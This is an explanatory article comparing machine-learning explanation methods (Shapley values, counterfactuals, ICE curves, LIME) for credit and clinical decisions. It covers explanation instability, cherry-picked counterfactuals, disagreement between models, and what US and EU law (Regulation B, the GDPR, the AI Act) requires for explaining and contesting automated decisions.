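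A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. The network gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet two of the five runs had no top-three feature in common, and credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This was an extreme case. The typical applicant in that dataset had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

Using more reference cases usually reduces disagreement. Increasing the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of Give Me Some Credit comparisons with different top three features from 49% to 19%. For the diabetes data, using all 313 training cases cut the share to almost zero. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends reporting the range of each feature's score and rank over several runs.

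### Many counterfactuals for one refusal

Counterfactual explanations leave open which change to report. The refused applicant from earlier (income 0.2, length 0.2, −1 contract) could get the loan with an income above 0.3, a length below 0.133, or the +1 contract, which would give a score of 1.0. Each option changes only one feature, so a bank that promises the explanation with the fewest changes can choose any of them, and may prefer not to mention the +1 contract.

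*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an auditor could notice such a choice. It defines a counterfactual as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's actual criterion. This is difficult to detect because the provider can look at the candidates before announcing a criterion. For instance, if the bank announces Euclidean distance, switching contracts counts as a change of 2, so a slightly shorter loan always ranks higher.

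In one simulation, a provider wanted to hide any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The model predicted people's incomes, and a randomised search produced ten candidate counterfactuals per person. When the provider claimed to choose the closest candidate, the auditor could rerun the search and find closer ones. When the provider claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, the first ten cases revealed no deception, but a larger audit found that 8 of the first 100 explanations changed more features than necessary.

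Quality scores are a poor substitute for such a check. Hinns and colleagues ran the search with many random seeds, with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. The search stops at the first success, so removing some options can by chance lead it to a better result.

People who see only the explanations can do little to check them unless they know what kind of model the provider uses. Suppose a bank says its model is linear but tells some refused applicants to shorten their loans and others to lengthen them. No linear model could produce both pieces of advice. Even an auditor with the full code can confirm only that the stated procedure yields the reported explanation, and cannot tell whether the provider also tried other procedures. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend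 fixing the procedure and the random seeds in advance, preferably through a shared standard for each industry.

### Different models, same decision

A bank usually has several models of similar accuracy to choose from. The best linear approximation to the loan model across the whole population is 2·x1, because length and contract type have no effect on average. Both models approve our first applicant. The linear model gives Shapley values of 1.0, 0 and 0, while the loan model gives 1.0, −0.3 and −0.3.

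Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how much Shapley values differ between models that make the same prediction. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, with average accuracies between 79% and 83%, and compared Shapley values only for cases that all five models put in the same class. Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons.

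The choice of model can change what an audit finds. In census data on income, the tree-based model's explanations consistently featured marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's featured education, sex and age. An auditor who checked whether sex was among the top three features would flag only the logistic regression, even though both models gave these people the same classification.

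Thackshanaramana concludes that the class of model drives the disagreement. A further experiment included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
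| tree-based and neural | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Model class clearly matters for linear and tree-based models, but explanations from two neural networks agree only slightly more than those from a neural network and a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the conclusion and suggests that neural networks trained from different starting points reach different solutions.

The study's main control, a comparison of XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed, is weaker than its correlation of exactly 1.000 suggests. With XGBoost's default settings, every tree uses all the cases and features, so changing the seed probably reproduced the same model.

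The study also used different SHAP software for each class of model, TreeSHAP for trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. When it used LIME for all models on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pairs shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, but the difference in SHAP software may account for part of the original gap. The direction of the effect is credible because a linear model can't represent interactions, but its size is less certain.

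Both explanations can be correct, since each describes a different model. An applicant needs the explanation of the model that the bank uses. The conflict is a bigger problem for a researcher who treats the explanation as a finding about the world, because an equally good model might have led to a different conclusion.

### Investigating a conflict

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient×Input in 7.0%. Common reasons were that the chosen method was newer or had better theory behind it, that its explanation matched their intuition, or that people generally use it for tabular data.

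Intuition is a risky guide for finding a model's mistakes. For example, the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" would have seemed the less plausible explanation. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to do so, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model. The often-quoted figure that 86% rely on arbitrary rules or don't know what to do comes from these 14 people.

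Measuring faithfulness may not resolve disagreements between explanations, because the measures can disagree too. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that popular measures of faithfulness correlate weakly, so the explanation method that ranks best by one measure often ranks worst by another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such measures for tabular data because users have many to choose from and no clear way to decide.

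Sarpong and Commey propose checking for simpler causes first:

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. One may explain a probability and the other the score behind it, or one may treat pixels as features and the other whole regions.
2. Compare the value functions and the reference data.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a longer, more accurate run.
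4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps don't explain the conflict.

The conflict between the loan applicant's gradient and Shapley values ends at step 2, because a gradient uses no reference data. Many of the conflicts Krishna and colleagues counted would end there too. Sarpong and Commey say of such methods that "it would be strange if they agreed". The disagreement between the repeated SHAP runs would end at step 3. If two programs compute Shapley values and pass the first three steps, their results should match, so any remaining difference points to a bug.

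The measured disagreement can still do harm, because the data scientists in the interviews read all these scores as measures of which features mattered most. A low rank correlation between a gradient and a Shapley value shows how often two users who read the scores this way would reach different conclusions, even though it isn't an error in either method.

### Does agreement mean that an explanation is reliable?

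Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat agreement as a practical sign of robustness. If TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME all associate long loans with bad credit risk, the pattern is less likely to be an artefact of one method. They add that agreement doesn't show that the model is correct or fair, or that the pattern is causal.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement mostly confirms that the values were calculated correctly. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on altered inputs, and unrealistic inputs can distort both explanations in the same way.

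Agreement between runs can be misleading. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* also tested a common shortcut that replaces the reference data with 100 cluster centres, which changes the quantity being estimated. The results hardly varied from run to run. But for a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data in 89% of comparisons. With ordinary random samples, which vary more between runs, they differed in only 6%.

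Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus between explanation methods a training objective, with a setting that controls how much disagreement remains. This may be useful if it makes the model easier to explain, but the agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Thackshanaramana uses agreement between models to decide when to trust an explanation. The proposed reliability score is the average rank correlation between the Shapley values from several models that make the same prediction. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well elsewhere. The test also measures only whether another model's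 explanation will be similar, so a bank whose model relies on an unusual pattern would get a low score for an explanation that correctly reveals that pattern.

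## Which explanation serves which purpose

People usually want an explanation in order to do something with it, and what they want to do determines which method suits them.

| Question | Suitable method | Likely to mislead | Report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant: what can I change? | counterfactual explanation | Shapley values | distance measure, features held fixed |
| Lender: what were the main reasons? | Shapley values | a single counterfactual | reference data, value function |
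| Clinician: how does risk vary with this measurement? | ICE curve | Shapley values | grid, patient's actual value, gaps in the data |
| Developer: which small changes break the model? | adversarial examples | Shapley values | distance measure, size limit, type of search |
| Auditor: does the model discriminate? | counterfactuals that change protected features, with Shapley values as a screen | counterfactuals the provider selected | combinations tested, value function, reference data |

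### Advice for a refused applicant

The refused loan applicant from earlier (income 0.2, length 0.2, −1 contract) has a score of −0.2. From a counterfactual explanation, this person can learn that the bank would approve a loan with a length just under 0.133. The Shapley values, in a comparison with all applicants, are 0.4 for income and −0.3 each for length and contract type. An income just above 0.3 would also get the loan, but someone who took the Shapley values as advice would leave income alone because it already counts in the applicant's favour.

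In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) treat this kind of advice as a recommendation, which assumes that the decision was legitimate and leaves the applicant to change. They also relay an argument that people have real options only if the advice is feasible and offers a choice of routes that differ in time and cost. The bank should therefore mention the income route and the other contract as well as the shorter loan.

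A counterfactual describes a different application but not how the applicant could achieve it, and changing one feature may change others. If this applicant would shorten the loan by the same amount as any rise in income, raising income by 0.05 would be enough, since the score would be 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. The counterfactual for income alone requires a rise of more than 0.1.

### A lender's main reasons

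In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary describes two acceptable ways of picking these reasons from a credit scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed.

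The commentary's two methods closely resemble Shapley values, although the regulation doesn't prescribe Shapley values. If a scorecard adds up points, a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points for it in the reference data. The two methods are then Shapley values with different reference data.

Interactions make the list less clear-cut. Length and contract type have equal Shapley values in the loan model, so both belong on the list with equal rank.

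The choice of reference data can also add a reason for the refusal. The commentary's two comparison groups happen to give the refused applicant the same shares. If the bank compares the applicant with everyone it approved, the shares are −0.04 for income and −0.94 each for length and contract type. Income now counts slightly against the applicant, so the bank should state which comparison group it used.

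A single counterfactual is a poor basis for a lender's list of reasons for refusing a loan. "An income above 0.3 would have been enough" is true, but restating it as "income too low" gives a reason that doesn't fit someone who earns more than the average applicant.

Even an accurate reason may be of limited use to the person who receives it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is told "insufficient credit history" but cannot check that assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

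### How risk varies with a measurement

Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend SHAP or LIME for explaining why a patient received a particular prediction, and partial dependence or ICE plots for showing how changing one variable affects predicted risk. They advise against using SHAP for the second purpose.

In one example of a SHAP explanation, the average predicted risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%, with age contributing +2 points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1. A doctor can't tell from the +4 whether slightly lower blood pressure would reduce the prediction by 3 points or not at all. An ICE curve for blood pressure shows how the prediction would change, but not how the patient's health would.

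The grid of values for an individual conditional expectation curve should suit the feature. In the heart disease data that Padmanabhan and colleagues use, maximum heart rate runs from 71 to 202, so any part of the curve outside that range would be extrapolation. Chest pain type has four categories coded 1 to 4, so separate points would be clearer than a line, which suggests values between the categories that don't exist.

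Reference data matter to clinicians too. Padmanabhan and colleagues report that Patient 22, whose chest pain lowered the prediction, had a predicted risk about 0.19, or roughly 36%, below average. These figures imply that the average was about 0.53 and the patient's risk about 0.34, which is low only by the standards of this dataset. In a screening programme for the general public, the same prediction would probably be well above average, and the Shapley values would add up to a positive number.

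### Looking for brittle features

A developer who wants to know which small changes break a model should search for adversarial examples. Shapley values can miss such weaknesses completely. In the example where income always equals rent, the conditional Shapley values were the same for robust and brittle models.

The distance measure affects what the search can find. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on marks specific to each hospital instead of signs of disease. An attack allowed to change every pixel very slightly is unlikely to draw such a mark, but one allowed to change a small patch completely has a better chance. A report that an attack "found nothing" is therefore uninformative unless it gives the distance measure and the size limit. It should also state whether the search was exact.

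Feature scores can be better for finding this second kind of weakness. The newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" was visible in its LIME explanations because the word was a recognisable feature. If a hospital's mark fills one region of an X-ray, scores for whole regions could similarly reveal a model's reliance on it. The developer can then cover the mark and check whether the prediction changes.

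### Looking for discrimination

An auditor can start with counterfactuals that change only a protected characteristic. Huang and Grote point out that these differ from the ones that help an applicant, because people can't easily change their race, sex or age. An explanation designed as advice will normally leave these features out, so the auditor has to request or generate counterfactuals that change them. Hinns and colleagues use a fictional applicant, Alice, to illustrate the risk of relying on the provider. The lender tells her that she needed to earn €10,000 more and work two more years, but not that she would also have got the loan if she had identified as male.

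Changing one characteristic at a time can miss changes that affect the prediction only in combination. Huang and Grote describe a model for which changing only an applicant's race to white, or only their gender to male, would not have led to an interview, but changing both would have. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially, from 3 for two yes-or-no characteristics to 1,023 for ten.

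Shapley values can help an auditor narrow down which characteristics to test. Suppose a model invites only white men to interview, and half of all applicants are white, half are men, and the two are independent. For a woman who isn't white, the ICE curves for race and sex are both flat. But a quarter of applicants get an interview, and revealing either characteristic lowers her expected result from 1/4 to 0, so race and sex each have a Shapley value of −1/8. These values give the auditor a reason to change both characteristics together, which shows that the model would have invited her if she were a white man.

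That example assumes that the model takes race and sex as direct inputs. The auditor needs the conditional value function to detect a proxy such as the applicant's neighbourhood. A Shapley value of zero for race is therefore ambiguous unless the auditor states which value function they used.

An individual counterfactual is also not enough to establish discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, his discrimination claim has a basis. He would still have to show that the disorder caused the poor result and that it was irrelevant to the work. His counterfactual would not establish discrimination against a whole group, because that requires comparing outcomes across the group.

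Auditors often lack data on protected characteristics. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets organisations process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The processing must be "strictly necessary", and the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

### What EU law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what this means for credit scoring. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data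 "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that, despite the refusal, suggested very good credit standing.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that she receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which that value stayed the same. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores covering a year so that she could check this information.

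The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

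That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which gives one variation that changes the decision. It also fits an ICE curve with the threshold marked on it, which covers every variation in one feature. A Shapley value fits less well, because it doesn't show what a different feature value would have led to. But the judgment also requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data went into the decision, and a list of feature scores could help with that. The Court names no method, and by using the word "could" it leaves the choice to the national court.

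If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This could matter for Shapley values, whose reference data may consist of other customers' records.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024), *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a second right. It applies to decisions based on the output of most types of high-risk AI system listed in an annex to the Act, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The main elements resemble a short list of feature scores, much like the American principal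 reasons. None of the methods compared here describes the system's role, since that concerns how people and software divided the work.

It is not entirely clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. Under Article 113 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. But the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in the annex, which cover fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the need for changes partly to delays in technical standards and national oversight.

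Article 86 wasn't postponed, so on its face it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed. A lender could argue that the Article 86 right has no practical effect until December 2027. The GDPR right doesn't depend on this classification.

### Is an explanation enough to contest a decision?

The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that the usual explanations don't give people sufficient grounds to get a decision overturned.

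By the lender's own standards, a refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid the loan, or because applicants with the same features repay often enough to meet the lender's threshold but the model estimates that they don't. To show that a refusal was wrong, an explanation would have to provide evidence of one of these errors in the applicant's own case.

A counterfactual can't show that a refusal was wrong, even combined with a sound intuition such as "very similar people should get the same decision". The refused loan applicant is only 0.055 away from the nearest point on the decision boundary, so someone almost identical would get a loan. If the two should be treated alike, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the other person's approval. Every model with a threshold separates some nearly identical people, so anyone close to the boundary could make the same complaint.

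Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods:

- A LIME score may have the opposite sign from what a correct intuition predicts, for instance if a higher income appears to reduce the chance of repayment. If LIME's linear model fits closely enough, this proves that the estimated probability is wrong for someone nearby. It doesn't prove that any decision is wrong. ICE curves and gradients can reveal the same kind of conflict.
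- An anchor may guarantee a refusal with 95% precision in the applicant's neighbourhood, while the applicant knows of facts that should be sufficient for approval. If more than 5% of the neighbourhood satisfies both rules, the model must refuse someone it should approve, but not necessarily this applicant.

Even a version of Shapley values designed for counterfactual questions may not reliably detect a model's errors on cases close to an applicant's, because it depends on the model's predictions for cases far from the applicant's.

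Three kinds of evidence have been proposed as grounds for reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally well-supported models. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, but 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is right, a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of getting it wrong. This evidence concerns the applicant's own case, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake, since the bank's model may be one of 70 that correctly refuse. It seems a better reason for a human review than for an automatic reversal.

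The second kind is an error in the applicant's data that changes the decision when corrected. If the bank recorded a loan length of 0.2 but the applicant asked for 0.1, the correct score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the bank should approve the loan. The bank has little basis for disputing this score, because its own model produces it.

The third kind is relevant information that the model doesn't use. For example, a student accused of cheating can show drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering additional evidence never increases the average error of the best possible decisions. In practice, the applicant has to persuade someone that the new evidence matters, because the model can't process it.

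#### Starting an inquiry

Huang and Grote set a lower bar for contesting a decision, requiring only enough evidence to trigger a review rather than to overturn the decision. By this standard, a counterfactual can be enough if it shows that the applicant's race made the difference. The applicant may rely on it even if a smaller change to something else would also have changed the decision, because whether a complaint counts shouldn't depend on a distance measure.

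The two positions are largely compatible. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a weak starting point for contesting a decision, and they deliberately leave discrimination aside. The standard for a review still has to exclude complaints that almost anyone near the boundary could make. A counterfactual that changes only a protected characteristic meets that standard much more easily than one showing that a slightly higher income would have been enough.

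Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactuals can help find errors in data or computation. An applicant who learns only that an income above 0.3 would have been enough has no reason to suspect that the bank recorded the wrong loan length. The ICE curve for length would show that any length below 0.133 leads to approval, so an applicant who also sees the recorded value of 0.2 can tell that the mistake matters.

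Both papers therefore recommend letting people query the model a limited number of times with inputs they choose. Each query returns a model output, like a point on an ICE curve, but the applicant can change several features at once and test combinations that the provider would prefer not to mention.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that people in the EU arguably already have rights to such access and to the other evidence they propose. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports part of this. The court confirmed that people can check whether the data about them are correct, and it approved of information about how different data would have changed the result. The ruling doesn't mention disagreement among models, so a right to that information rests on a broader reading of the GDPR. Providing that information would also cost more, because the lender would have to train and vet several models instead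 of one.
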